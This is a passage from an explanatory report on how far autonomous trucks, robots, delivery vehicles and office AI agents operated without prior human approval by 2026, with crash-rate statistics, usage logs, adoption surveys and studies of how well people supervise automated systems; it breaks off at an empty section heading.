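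At launch, Aurora's trucks could run without a human driver only in good weather, with steady winds up to 25 miles an hour. Aurora said in February 2026 that bad weather had restricted its driverless work in Texas about 40 per cent of the time in the previous year. A haulage company would find it hard to give up its drivers under those limits, because it would still need them whenever it rained. New software approved in early 2026 let the trucks drive in rain, fog and strong wind.

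The same update opened a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix, where autonomy has a clearer commercial advantage. American rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving before a ten-hour rest. At an average of 60 miles an hour, the trip takes about 17 hours without a rest stop and about 27 hours with one driver. Aurora says it can cut the time "nearly in half". Eliminating the rest stop would cut it by more than a third, so Aurora would also need to save time elsewhere.

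By July 2026 Aurora had ten routes across the southern United States and was introducing trucks from another manufacturer, International, with nobody in the front seats. An employee sometimes rides in the back to give feedback and help at the roadside. Aurora says this person neither drives nor supervises the driving.

The daily distances are still modest. Between January and the end of June 2026, Aurora's whole fleet averaged roughly 1,250 driverless miles a day, equal to five or six one-way trips between Dallas and Houston. If the October total was only slightly above 500,000 miles, the average then fell by about half, perhaps because Aurora was changing over to the new trucks.

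Reports differ on the size of Aurora's fleet. Financial Express gives The Wall Street Journal's figure of 30 trucks, due to rise to 200 by the end of the year. In late October, Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reported that more than 20 had been built and were about to join the fleet. *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), published on 4 December, describes more than 20 as either built or in the fleet. The counts may differ because some include older trucks and others include new ones that aren't yet in service. finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) attributes slow assembly to late parts and quality checks. Even if production reached the planned 20 trucks a week from early December, the fleet would end the year well short of 200.

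### What Gatik's 60,000 orders could mean

Gatik, a Californian company, uses smaller trucks to move goods between distribution centres and shops. FreightWaves' *Gatik launches fully driverless commercial trucking operations* reported in January 2026 that Gatik had been running trucks without a driver or observer since mid-2025. The company reported 60,000 orders, more than 2,000 hours of operation and more than 10,000 miles on public roads, all without a driver. It had ten driverless trucks.

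The figures for Gatik's trucks appear inconsistent. They work out to one-sixth of a mile per order, 30 orders an hour and an average speed of five miles an hour, but no truck can make 30 separate deliveries in an hour, and Gatik's trucks drive at up to 65 miles an hour.

The most likely explanation is that each trip carried many orders. If a truck took 100 online grocery orders at a time from a warehouse to a shop, 60,000 orders would need 600 journeys averaging about 17 miles, which is reasonable for deliveries around a city. Driving them at 30 miles an hour would take only about 330 of the 2,000 hours. The trucks might have spent the rest loading, waiting or moving around private yards, which the mileage excludes because it covers only public roads. Some orders may also have travelled entirely on private land.

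Gatik's longest routes are up to 400 miles, but 25 trips of that length would account for all 10,000 driverless miles, so nearly all its driverless work must have been on short routes. The 2,000 driverless hours, spread over about seven months, average less than ten a day for the whole fleet, although the company says its trucks run almost round the clock. Either most of the ten trucks joined late, or a person was still in the cab for many of their working hours.

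The road mileage is the most useful of these figures for comparing Gatik with other companies, and it is about a twentieth of what Aurora had probably covered by the same time. Gatik told FreightWaves that it had no incidents, and that independent testing organisations had reviewed "critical components" of its safety framework before the launch. That phrase doesn't specify how much of the framework they reviewed.

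### Kodiak, Volvo and the people still aboard

Kodiak, another Californian company, has used trucks with empty cabs since December 2024 to carry sand for Atlas Energy Solutions, a supplier to oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. Heavy Duty Trucking reported ten of these trucks in operation in the third quarter of 2025. By the end of June 2026, Atlas had 35 trucks with Kodiak's system, and they had logged more than 40,000 paid hours. By comparison, Aurora's 500,000 miles would take a little over 8,000 hours at 60 miles an hour. However, much of Kodiak's work in the basin is on private roads with little traffic.

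In September 2026, Kodiak's trucks still carried an observer on the motorway between Dallas and Houston. The observer could take control but had not needed to on recent deliveries, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). The company had driven more than 3.5 million miles on that route with safety drivers since 2019. By its own measure, its safety case was 93 per cent complete. That figure is hard to interpret because the last few claims may well be the hardest to prove. UA.News' *Kodiak to supply DTL with 75 driverless trucks for US highways* gives December 2026 as the planned date for removing the observer.

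Volvo Autonomous Solutions, part of the Swedish truck maker, also kept safety drivers in its vehicles. FreightWaves' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions to remove safety drivers in Q1 2027* reported in June 2026 that the company had about 20 trucks carrying freight from Dallas and Fort Worth. The trucks use Aurora's driving system, which was already operating other vehicles without a driver. A safety case covers a particular truck as well as its software, so different brakes or steering require new evidence.

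| Company and route | Who was aboard at the latest report | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, southern United States | Nobody in the front of the new trucks; sometimes an employee in the back who cannot take control | 20 to 30 |
| Gatik, Texas, Arkansas and Arizona | Nobody in its driverless trucks | 10 |
| Kodiak, Permian Basin | Nobody | 35 |
| Kodiak, Dallas–Houston | An observer who can take control | Not given |
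| Volvo, Texas and Oklahoma | A safety driver | About 20 |

A truck with a safety driver still operates autonomously, but under live supervision. The company must still pay the driver and comply with limits on working hours.

Aurora, Gatik and Kodiak together had about 25 trucks running without a human driver around the end of 2025. The United States has several million heavy trucks.

### What 500,000 miles can show about safety

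The Federal Highway Administration estimated that large trucks drove about 330 billion miles in the United States in 2022. At that rate they cover 500,000 miles every 48 seconds. Aurora's driverless mileage up to October 2026 therefore equals less than a minute of the country's truck traffic, and its share in 2025 was less than one mile in a million.

That is also far too little driving to show whether the trucks cause fewer deaths. Statisticians have a simple method, the rule of three, for judging a record with no bad events. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a steady rate of *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *N* miles is then

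P(no fatal crash) = e^(−rN)

The upper limit of the rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *rN* = 2.996, so the upper limit is about 3/*N*.

Aurora's 500,000 miles without a fatal crash put the upper limit on its fatal crash rate, at 95 per cent confidence, at 600 per 100 million miles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted about 5,800 large trucks in fatal crashes in 2022, or roughly 1.8 per 100 million miles. Aurora's record therefore can't rule out that its trucks are more than 300 times as likely as ordinary ones to be in a fatal crash, though nobody has good reason to think they are. Average human drivers would also have more than a 99 per cent chance of covering 500,000 miles without a fatal crash.

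Aurora would need about 170 million miles without a fatal crash to show with the same confidence that its trucks are no worse than average. That would take roughly 370 years at the fleet's pace in the first half of 2026, or less than six years with 200 trucks each driving 150,000 miles a year. A single fatal crash, even one that another driver caused, would raise the requirement to about 270 million miles.

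Less serious crashes are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. Police record roughly half a million large trucks in crashes each year, or about 150 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 0.75 crashes in 500,000 miles and would have none about 47 per cent of the time. A few million miles would be enough for a useful comparison if companies reported every crash in the same way as the police do.

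The comparison has other problems. Aurora's crash rate ought to be lower than the national average even if its software is no better than a human driver, because motorways are safer per mile than ordinary roads and its trucks spent much of 2025 avoiding bad weather. Aurora had also released four versions of the software by February 2026, and a fault in the latest wouldn't show up in miles driven by the first. Supervised miles can't simply be added to the total, because safety drivers may have prevented crashes that would otherwise have happened.

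Aurora reported no collisions "attributed" to its system in the first 250,000 miles, which excludes any collisions the company blames on someone else. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents American truckers, complained to the government in October 2025 that mostly voluntary reporting left the public "in the dark" about the vehicles' reliability. The association has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but outsiders do need complete crash reports to check a company's claims.

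In 2022, a truck from TuSimple, another developer, suddenly swerved across a motorway in Arizona and hit a concrete barrier. After the supervisors on board switched the system on, it had followed a steering command that was more than two minutes old. Nobody was seriously hurt. A short record can miss this kind of fault, because one that depends on restarting the system at the wrong moment could easily go unnoticed for hundreds of thousands of miles.

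### Mines and ports before 2025

Kodiak's work in the Permian Basin resembles what mining companies have done since 2008, when Codelco in Chile and Rio Tinto in Australia began using driverless trucks to haul ore. Caterpillar and Komatsu, the main suppliers, have since each equipped hundreds of trucks. Ports began using driverless vehicles even earlier. In 1993, a terminal in Rotterdam introduced them to carry containers between the quay cranes and the storage yard.

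A closed site removes many of the hardest parts of driving. The owner decides who may enter and can put a transmitter on every vehicle, so the trucks don't have to recognise each one by sight. The owner can also move a road or ban pedestrians to simplify the driving. If the software can't interpret a situation, the truck can usually stop where it is, whereas stopping in a motorway lane could cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent.

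These measures don't remove the danger completely. In 2014, at BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine in Australia, a water cart driven by a person turned into the path of an autonomous truck, which couldn't stop in time to avoid a collision. Everyone on the site was supposed to follow its traffic rules, and operators of driverless trucks can't expect as much from people on public roads.

The haul trucks at these sites have no drivers in their cabs, but people still do a good deal of the other work. They operate many of the excavators that load the trucks, maintain the roads and machines, and deal with problems from a control room. Rio Tinto's control room is in Perth, well over 1,000 kilometres from its mines.

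### Warehouse robots and the people who pick the goods

Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, across more than 300 sites. The company had about 1.5 million employees at the time. Many of the robots are low, wheeled machines that slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker. Software assigns their trips and prevents collisions, without a person approving each trip. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, developed these machines.

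By the end of 2025, shelf-carrying robots were the clearest example in this section of systems doing a large share of an industry's work without prior human approval. However, they were doing this long before anyone predicted AI agents, and in very controlled conditions. Most work behind fences on a flat floor with markers to guide them. A worker who enters the fenced area wears a vest with a transmitter that makes nearby robots slow down or stop.

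At the end of the robot's journey, a person usually still takes the product off the shelf. This is difficult to automate because a shelf may hold a glass jar next to a soft toy and a loose cable. In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot arm with a sense of touch, which the company said could handle about three-quarters of the types of item it stores. When the arm can't manage an item, it escalates the task to a person. Most of the million robots replace the walking that workers used to do between the shelves, so they are not equivalent to a million warehouse workers.

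### Delivery vans in China and drones

Chinese delivery companies had far more driverless vehicles on public roads than the American truck companies did. Neolix, one of the largest makers, reported in late 2025 that it had delivered more than 10,000 of its small electric vans, which have no cab. A typical van carries several hundred parcels from a sorting depot to a neighbourhood delivery station, travelling much more slowly than a motorway truck.

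Driverless delivery vans are easier to make safe than trucks because they are much lighter and slow enough to stop within a few metres. But they drive on more complicated streets, with scooters, pedestrians and parked cars. Workers load the vans, remote staff help when one gets stuck, and couriers usually take the parcels from the station to people's doors. The van replaces the driver on the middle part of the journey, which varies least from day to day.

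Delivery drones were also an established service in some places. Zipline, an American company, began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016 and announced its two-millionth delivery in January 2026. Staff pack the goods and prepare the aircraft, which then fly the route, drop or lower the parcel and return by themselves. One person can supervise several flights live, so each aircraft doesn't need its own pilot. Drones avoid most of the traffic that makes driving hard, but they can carry only a few kilograms.

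In October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one shortly after the other. Drones with the same software and the same information are likely to make the same mistake, whereas a second human pilot may well notice the crane. After one crash, an operator therefore has to ground the rest of the fleet quickly.

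## Office agents in hospitals and freight companies: usage logs and surveys

Much of the prediction for 2025 concerned desk work that an agent can do by email, telephone and ordinary office software. In freight, this includes agreeing a price, entering the order and booking a warehouse time before each shipment. Hospitals have similar work in scheduling, billing and dealing with insurers. Before 2025, at least one large freight company was already letting agents send prices to customers without a person's approval. Most surveys and usage logs don't record who approved what, so it is harder to tell how common this was.

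### From an emailed request to a booked truck

C.H. Robinson, the largest freight broker in the United States, arranges transport for companies' goods, mostly in other firms' trucks. The steps and times below come from *LeanAI* (2026), the company's presentation about its agents.

Suppose a food company emails C.H. Robinson to ask the price of sending a truckload of tinned tomatoes from Chicago to Dallas. Software first classifies the request. According to The Trucker, it can detect when a customer wants prices for both a whole truck and part of a shared one. An agent then gets a price from a separate pricing program and emails the quote to the customer, all within about 32 seconds. C.H. Robinson's account team for that customer has set the pricing strategy in advance.

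The agent operates autonomously, sending quotes without anyone approving them first. C.H. Robinson marks a "human in the loop" at this stage, but this means that the account team gives feedback afterwards to improve later quotes.

If the food company accepts, it emails an order, and another agent reads the email and enters the order in about 90 seconds. Software then chooses and requests a pickup time in about a minute. Once the time is confirmed, the software lists the load for trucking companies to book. The account team sets up and maintains the software for both steps, but as the company describes them, neither step includes approval of individual orders. The trucking company can still turn the load down. C.H. Robinson says trucking companies book the loads its AI recommends four times faster.

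C.H. Robinson also uses agents to follow up on shipments that share a truck with other customers' freight. If nobody has confirmed a pickup, one agent phones the trucking company and another decides what to do next based on the answer. FreightWaves' *How C.H. Robinson is using AI to fix LTL’s missed pickup problem* reports that agents handle 95 per cent of these checks and escalate the exceptions to staff. It also reports that this saves more than 350 hours of work a day and that wasted return trips have fallen by 42 per cent.

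C.H. Robinson can let agents send quotes because a wrong price costs it fairly little. If the price is too low, the company loses money on one load, and if it is too high, the customer goes elsewhere. The main gain seems to be that more customers get an answer. In FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?*, the company's finance chief says it receives about 600,000 quote requests a year. Staff used to answer 60 to 65 per cent of them, usually after 17 to 20 minutes, and the agent answers them all. More than 200,000 of the quotes it sends each year would therefore not have been sent before.

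This service passed the first three of the four tests for the prediction early. C.H. Robinson (2024) announced in October that its staff had stopped handling over 10,000 email transactions a day by hand. The service's share of the company's work is less impressive. Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle* reported more than 3 million completed tasks in spring 2025, including over a million quotes and a million orders. Minnesota Star Tribune's *Eden Prairie's C.H. Robinson, a logistics stalwart, disrupting industry with AI* (2025) still gave "more than 3 million" on 23 December, so the true total was probably higher by then. The company manages about 37 million shipments a year, and each needs several tasks. Even if the agents had done all 3 million tasks in a single year, they would have done only one for every 12 shipments.

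By June 2026 C.H. Robinson was claiming much more for one division, which runs the whole shipping department for some customers. Its president told FreightWaves, in *C.H. Robinson's next AI step*, that an agent called the Planner was autonomously driving 92 per cent of those customers' shipments. Staff may never have touched those shipments, or may have stepped in only when something went wrong. All these figures come from the company, whose share price has nearly tripled in a little over two years, partly because of its enthusiasm for AI.

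Shipping by sea was harder to automate. One agent has to work out which of Shanghai's two ports a customer means before it can price a container from the city, while another checks the changing fees at 43 terminals every day. In October 2026 C.H. Robinson said its agents had sent over 80,000 quotes for sea and air freight, each in two to three minutes instead of one to three days. The company said only that AI "helps with" the documents for customs clearance, where a mistake can break the law.

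### Getting an insurer to pay for a scan

American insurers often won't pay for a scan or an operation unless they have agreed to it first. This is called prior authorisation, and it refers to approval of the treatment, not of an AI's actions. Suppose a doctor orders a knee MRI for a patient. Hospital staff check whether the patient's insurance covers it and what conditions apply, such as six weeks of physiotherapy first. They then find proof of the physiotherapy in the patient's record, send the request and wait for the insurer's decision.

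*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that prepares and obtains these approvals for clinicians. Its developers fixed the order of the work. The agent looks up the insurance cover, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and finally identifies risks. In the knee case, a risk might be a missing note from the physiotherapist. The agent decides how to do each step but can't change the sequence or the goal.

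A language model then scores its confidence in each result. Experts receive the low-confidence cases and check a random sample of the others. A hospital could reasonably advertise this as automated prior authorisation whether or not a clinician still has to send each remaining request to the insurer. If a clinician does, the agent is an assistant that helps them decide which requests to check most closely. If the requests go straight to the insurer, the agent operates autonomously, with escalation and review afterwards.

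Mistakes also take longer to show here than in freight quotes. The developers may learn that a request was faulty only when the hospital loses money or the patient's approval comes late. A false statement that the patient has finished physiotherapy might go unnoticed unless the insurer asks for proof. There was also no public data for testing the agent on this work, so experts had to spend several months building a set of examples.

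Handling appointment calls takes less medical knowledge. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* mentions a dental office where an AI agent answers late-night calls that used to go to voicemail. If such an agent can book an appointment without staff confirming it, it operates autonomously. Most callers lose little if it picks the wrong slot. But a caller with a swelling face and trouble breathing needs an ambulance, so the agent must recognise an emergency even when the caller asks only for an appointment.

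### A million actions in Anthropic's logs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best data on what agents do at work. The study covers agents built on the company's Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. Its researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a piece of code, opening a customer's record or sending an email. The calls came through the interface that other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Claude then classified each call by industry, by whether a person seemed to be involved and by whether anyone could undo the action.

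Software engineering accounted for almost 50 per cent of the calls. Anthropic writes that no other field made up more than a few per cent, although Cosmic, a software company, puts back-office automation at 9.1 per cent in its summary of the same data. Anthropic also named business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, but not healthcare or logistics. An agent that books trucks or fills in insurance forms might well count as back-office automation, so the two industries could have a larger share than these categories show, though it would still be much smaller than programming's.

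A person seemed to be involved in 73 per cent of the calls. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none but was nearly always right when it reported none. At least 27 per cent of the calls, or about 270,000 in the sample, therefore showed no sign of a person. Being involved is also a much weaker condition than approving the action, since someone who tells an agent to clear out a mailbox and then leaves is arguably involved in everything it deletes.

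The figure could also be too high, because Anthropic can't see what happens after a call leaves its systems. A customer's own software might hold every outgoing email until a manager approves it, but the logs would show only that an agent sent an email. The share of calls that took effect without prior approval could therefore be well above 27 per cent or somewhat below it.

Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, or one call in 125, seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer. A share this low can still include a serious mistake, because most calls in any job only look something up or change a draft. An agent that made 124 harmless calls and then sent a customer the wrong price would have the same share of irreversible actions.

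Counting calls also gives programming too much weight. An agent that writes software may edit files hundreds of times in one job, while one that books a pickup may need only a handful of calls, so programming's half of the calls doesn't mean that half of the agents write software. Some of the activity was testing rather than everyday use, and Anthropic couldn't separate the two. It also couldn't tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered had gone through. Agents built on other companies' models may behave differently.

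### Whether people trust agents too little

Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Most of the evidence comes from its programming agent, Claude Code, because Anthropic can follow whole sessions there. The agent typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The cutoff for the longest one in a thousand runs rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' habits mattered as well as the models' abilities.

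Claude Code asks permission for every action unless the user changes the setting. New users let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users had moved from approving actions in advance towards supervising them live, and they interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of runs compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

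Anthropic also points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of nearly five hours on METR's tests, though it concedes that the comparison is loose. Claude's record on real work was similar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, in November 2025, just before Opus 4.5 came out, Claude succeeded at about 60 per cent of tasks under an hour that came through other companies' software and about 45 per cent of those over five hours. In ordinary chats, where people could correct Claude, Anthropic estimated that success would stay above 50 per cent for tasks of up to 19 hours. Those corrections probably explain much of the difference, though people may also bring different tasks to a chat.

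The overhang is most plausible in programming, where a developer can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in medicine or law may take much more effort, so trust may grow more slowly there. A hospital that still requires a clinician's approval for this reason isn't necessarily underestimating the software.

Anthropic's later studies covered different products. *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions with the company's agent for office work in May 2026. Business operations was the largest category, and roughly half of all use was for tasks that many jobs include but few people consider their main work. Agents clearly had users outside programming by then, but data on one office product can't show whether programming's share of all agent activity had fallen.

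### How developers limit their agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that build agents and collected 306 survey responses from people who build them. Of those responses, 86 concerned agents already in regular use or on trial. The researchers found many of the respondents through events at the University of California, Berkeley, and their own professional networks, so the sample probably leans towards teams that know a lot about agents. Even these teams closely limited what their agents could do on their own.

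Of the 60 developers who answered the question, 68 per cent said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set out the sequence of tasks in advance, as the developers of the insurance agent had. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

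Short runs give small errors less chance to compound. The developers said reliability was their main difficulty, and many dealt with it by limiting the agent rather than improving the model. Some agents could only read information and file a report, and an engineer then decided what to change.

The prediction is about whether AI acts without human approval, which the number of steps an agent takes doesn't measure. C.H. Robinson's agent might need only three steps to read an email, get a price and send the customer a quote, but no one approves the quote first. An agent that took fifty steps to prepare a report for a doctor to accept or reject would still only be assisting the doctor.

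The survey also asked how developers check what their agents produce. Of the 31 who answered, 74 per cent had people check the output, 52 per cent used another language model and 42 per cent used fixed rules, with many combining methods. The 74 per cent includes checks during development as well as in daily use, so it isn't the share of agents that need prior approval. In the cases covered by the interviews, though, people often made the final decision, even when the agent served customers. About half the agents in the survey served the company's own employees, who can catch a mistake before it reaches anyone outside.

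### What surveys count as using agents

Surveys of adoption cover many more organisations, but their questions are vaguer. The best known are by the consultancy McKinsey, the research firm Gartner and the US Census Bureau. The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their technology. Working with a research partner, Anthropic surveyed technical managers for its *2026 State of AI Agents Report*.

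| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, mid-2025 | 1,993 people in 105 countries | Agents anywhere in the organisation | 23 per cent expanding their use, another 39 per cent experimenting |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | More than 500 technical leaders | Agents for work with several stages | 57 per cent; 16 per cent for work that crosses departments |
| Census Bureau, most of 2025 | A large sample of American businesses | Any AI used to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | 9 to 10 per cent |
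| Census Bureau, from late 2025 | The same | Any AI used in any business function in the past two weeks | About 17 per cent |
| Gartner, early 2025 | 120 supply-chain leaders already using AI | A formal AI strategy | 23 per cent |
| American Hospital Association, 2024 | American hospitals | Predictive AI linked to patient records | 71 per cent |

The share of organisations that used the technology in 2025 could be given as 10 or 62 per cent, depending on the survey. The 62 per cent combines two groups in McKinsey's survey, the 23 per cent that were expanding their use of agents and the 39 per cent that were only experimenting. Even the 23 per cent overstates how widely agents were used, because it includes companies that used them in a single department. No more than 10 per cent of McKinsey's respondents reported expanding their use of agents in any one business function.

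The Census Bureau's figures depend heavily on the wording of the question. A haulage company that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one a few weeks later. The bureau's sample is the only one in the table designed to represent American businesses of every size, including the many small firms without a technical manager to fill in Anthropic's survey. But the bureau's survey covers AI in general, so it gives only a rough upper limit on the use of agents.

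The hospital figure of 71 per cent is high because it counts predictive AI, which is an older and broader category than agents. A hospital with no agents could be included because it uses software to estimate which patients are likely to miss an appointment, even if a clerk then decides whether to phone them. Scheduling and billing, the tasks that forecasters expected agents to take over, were among the fastest-growing uses of predictive AI.

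Even a survey question about agents alone would not show whether they act autonomously. One freight broker may be trying an agent on last month's emails, another may have it draft quotes for staff to send, and a third may let it send them. All three could say they use agents, but only the third's agent operates autonomously. A better question would be what the person does. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes five levels based on the user's role, from an operator who directs the agent to an observer who only watches. None of the results above distinguishes between those roles.

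### The time that checking takes

Interviews give a better idea of what keeps people involved. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 American companies that paid for Claude, including dental groups and a trucking firm, and examined nearly 300 uses of AI. The companies weren't a representative sample. According to Inc. Russia, the problem mentioned most often, 49 times, was the amount of AI output that people had to check. Regulators came up only four times. In 5 per cent of the uses, checking cancelled out the time the AI saved.

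One company had expected AI to let it hire 90 per cent fewer people to process requests than it had planned. Its staff were supposed to check each request in two minutes, but they kept spending more than ten on some. At ten minutes per request, one person can check six an hour instead of thirty. The planned saving therefore depended on how far the staff trusted the software, and they may have had good reason to distrust it. At another company, expert reviewers resisted an automated approval process, and managers considered offering them gift cards to use it, according to Under30CEO.

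Anthropic has the same difficulty in its own offices. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only the agents that staff use interactively. Even for employees in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Many now build tools that show them what the agents are doing instead.

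## Studies of how well people supervise autonomous systems

Many of the services described so far depend on a person to catch the AI's mistakes, such as a doctor signing renewals or an observer in the cab of a truck. Researchers can test this by planting mistakes and counting how many people notice them, and in medicine the results have mostly been poor.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to judge the models' answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o. For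 half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Doctors offered unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If these averages cover all six cases and the whole gap came from the three altered ones, the doctors lost about 28 points on those three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

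The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* made that comparison, using an AI system that suggested diagnoses while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it reached the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9 per cent of cases, compared with 40.4 per cent for doctors who didn't see it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of what looks like blind trust may therefore come from cases that mislead both doctors and software. Such cases also make supervision less effective, because a reviewer who would have made the same mistake is unlikely to catch it.

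Other experiments found a clearer effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved accuracy, but wrong advice reduced it below the unaided level. Experience only partly protects against wrong advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a mammography experiment in which radiologists of all experience levels classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists classified about 20 per cent correctly and very experienced ones about 46 per cent.

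In the study closest to everyday prior approval, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before sending. Four drafts contained a factual error or an omission serious enough to risk harm. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

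On those figures, doctors reviewing the drafts caught a given error only about 30 per cent of the time. The study was small, and the doctors were not replying to real patients. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, and reviewers would probably be less alert if only one draft in several hundred did.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A supervisor also has to stay good at the task being supervised. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such software in late 2021 and used it for only some examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per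 cent of 795 patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

Experienced doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth within months, and AI may have caused the fall. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that every participant had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time, as Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London objected in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, against 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used the software. The detection rate in the later examinations with AI was 25.3 per cent, also lower than before the software arrived, which suggests that the patients or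 the working conditions had changed. The researchers were struck that the fall was larger at centres with higher starting rates, but chance could explain part of that, since a centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will often have a lower rate in the next.

A Norwegian trial didn't find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory test.

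| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |
| Six experienced | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than at the start and five found them more often, which is roughly what chance would produce. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

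The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could fade once the AI is gone. That wouldn't help most supervisors, because a doctor who reviews an AI system's decisions uses it every day, like the doctors in Poland, and has to spot what it missed while still used to relying on it.

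### How quickly drivers take over

Supervising a vehicle takes less expertise than supervising a diagnosis, but much faster reactions. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts. Half of the volunteers drove cars with a Level 2 system, which still required them to watch the road. After a month in which the system worked well, those drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

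Takeover time is how long a driver needs to resume control after a warning or a hazard. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Many of those studies staged emergencies, which make people hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, instead asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when they felt ready. Drivers who had been watching the road took a median of about 4.6 seconds, those who had been reading took about 6.1, and the slowest driver overall took nearly 26 seconds.

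At 65 miles an hour, a truck travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds, 180 metres in 6.1 seconds and 750 metres in 26 seconds. A loaded truck then needs roughly another 160 metres to stop. Takeover time covers only the period until a driver starts to act, and someone who has just looked up from a book may brake or steer before understanding what is happening.

Most of this research used simulators, in which people expect something to happen, whereas a paid safety driver may watch an empty road for months. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was longer than most drivers in the experiments needed to take over. But the software didn't recognise her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was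 looking at a phone until about a second before the crash.

Level 4 systems stop safely on their own instead of handing control to a person. Observers who can take control, such as those in Kodiak's trucks between Dallas and Houston, still have to stay alert for as long as the company relies on them to prevent crashes.

### What remote assistants do

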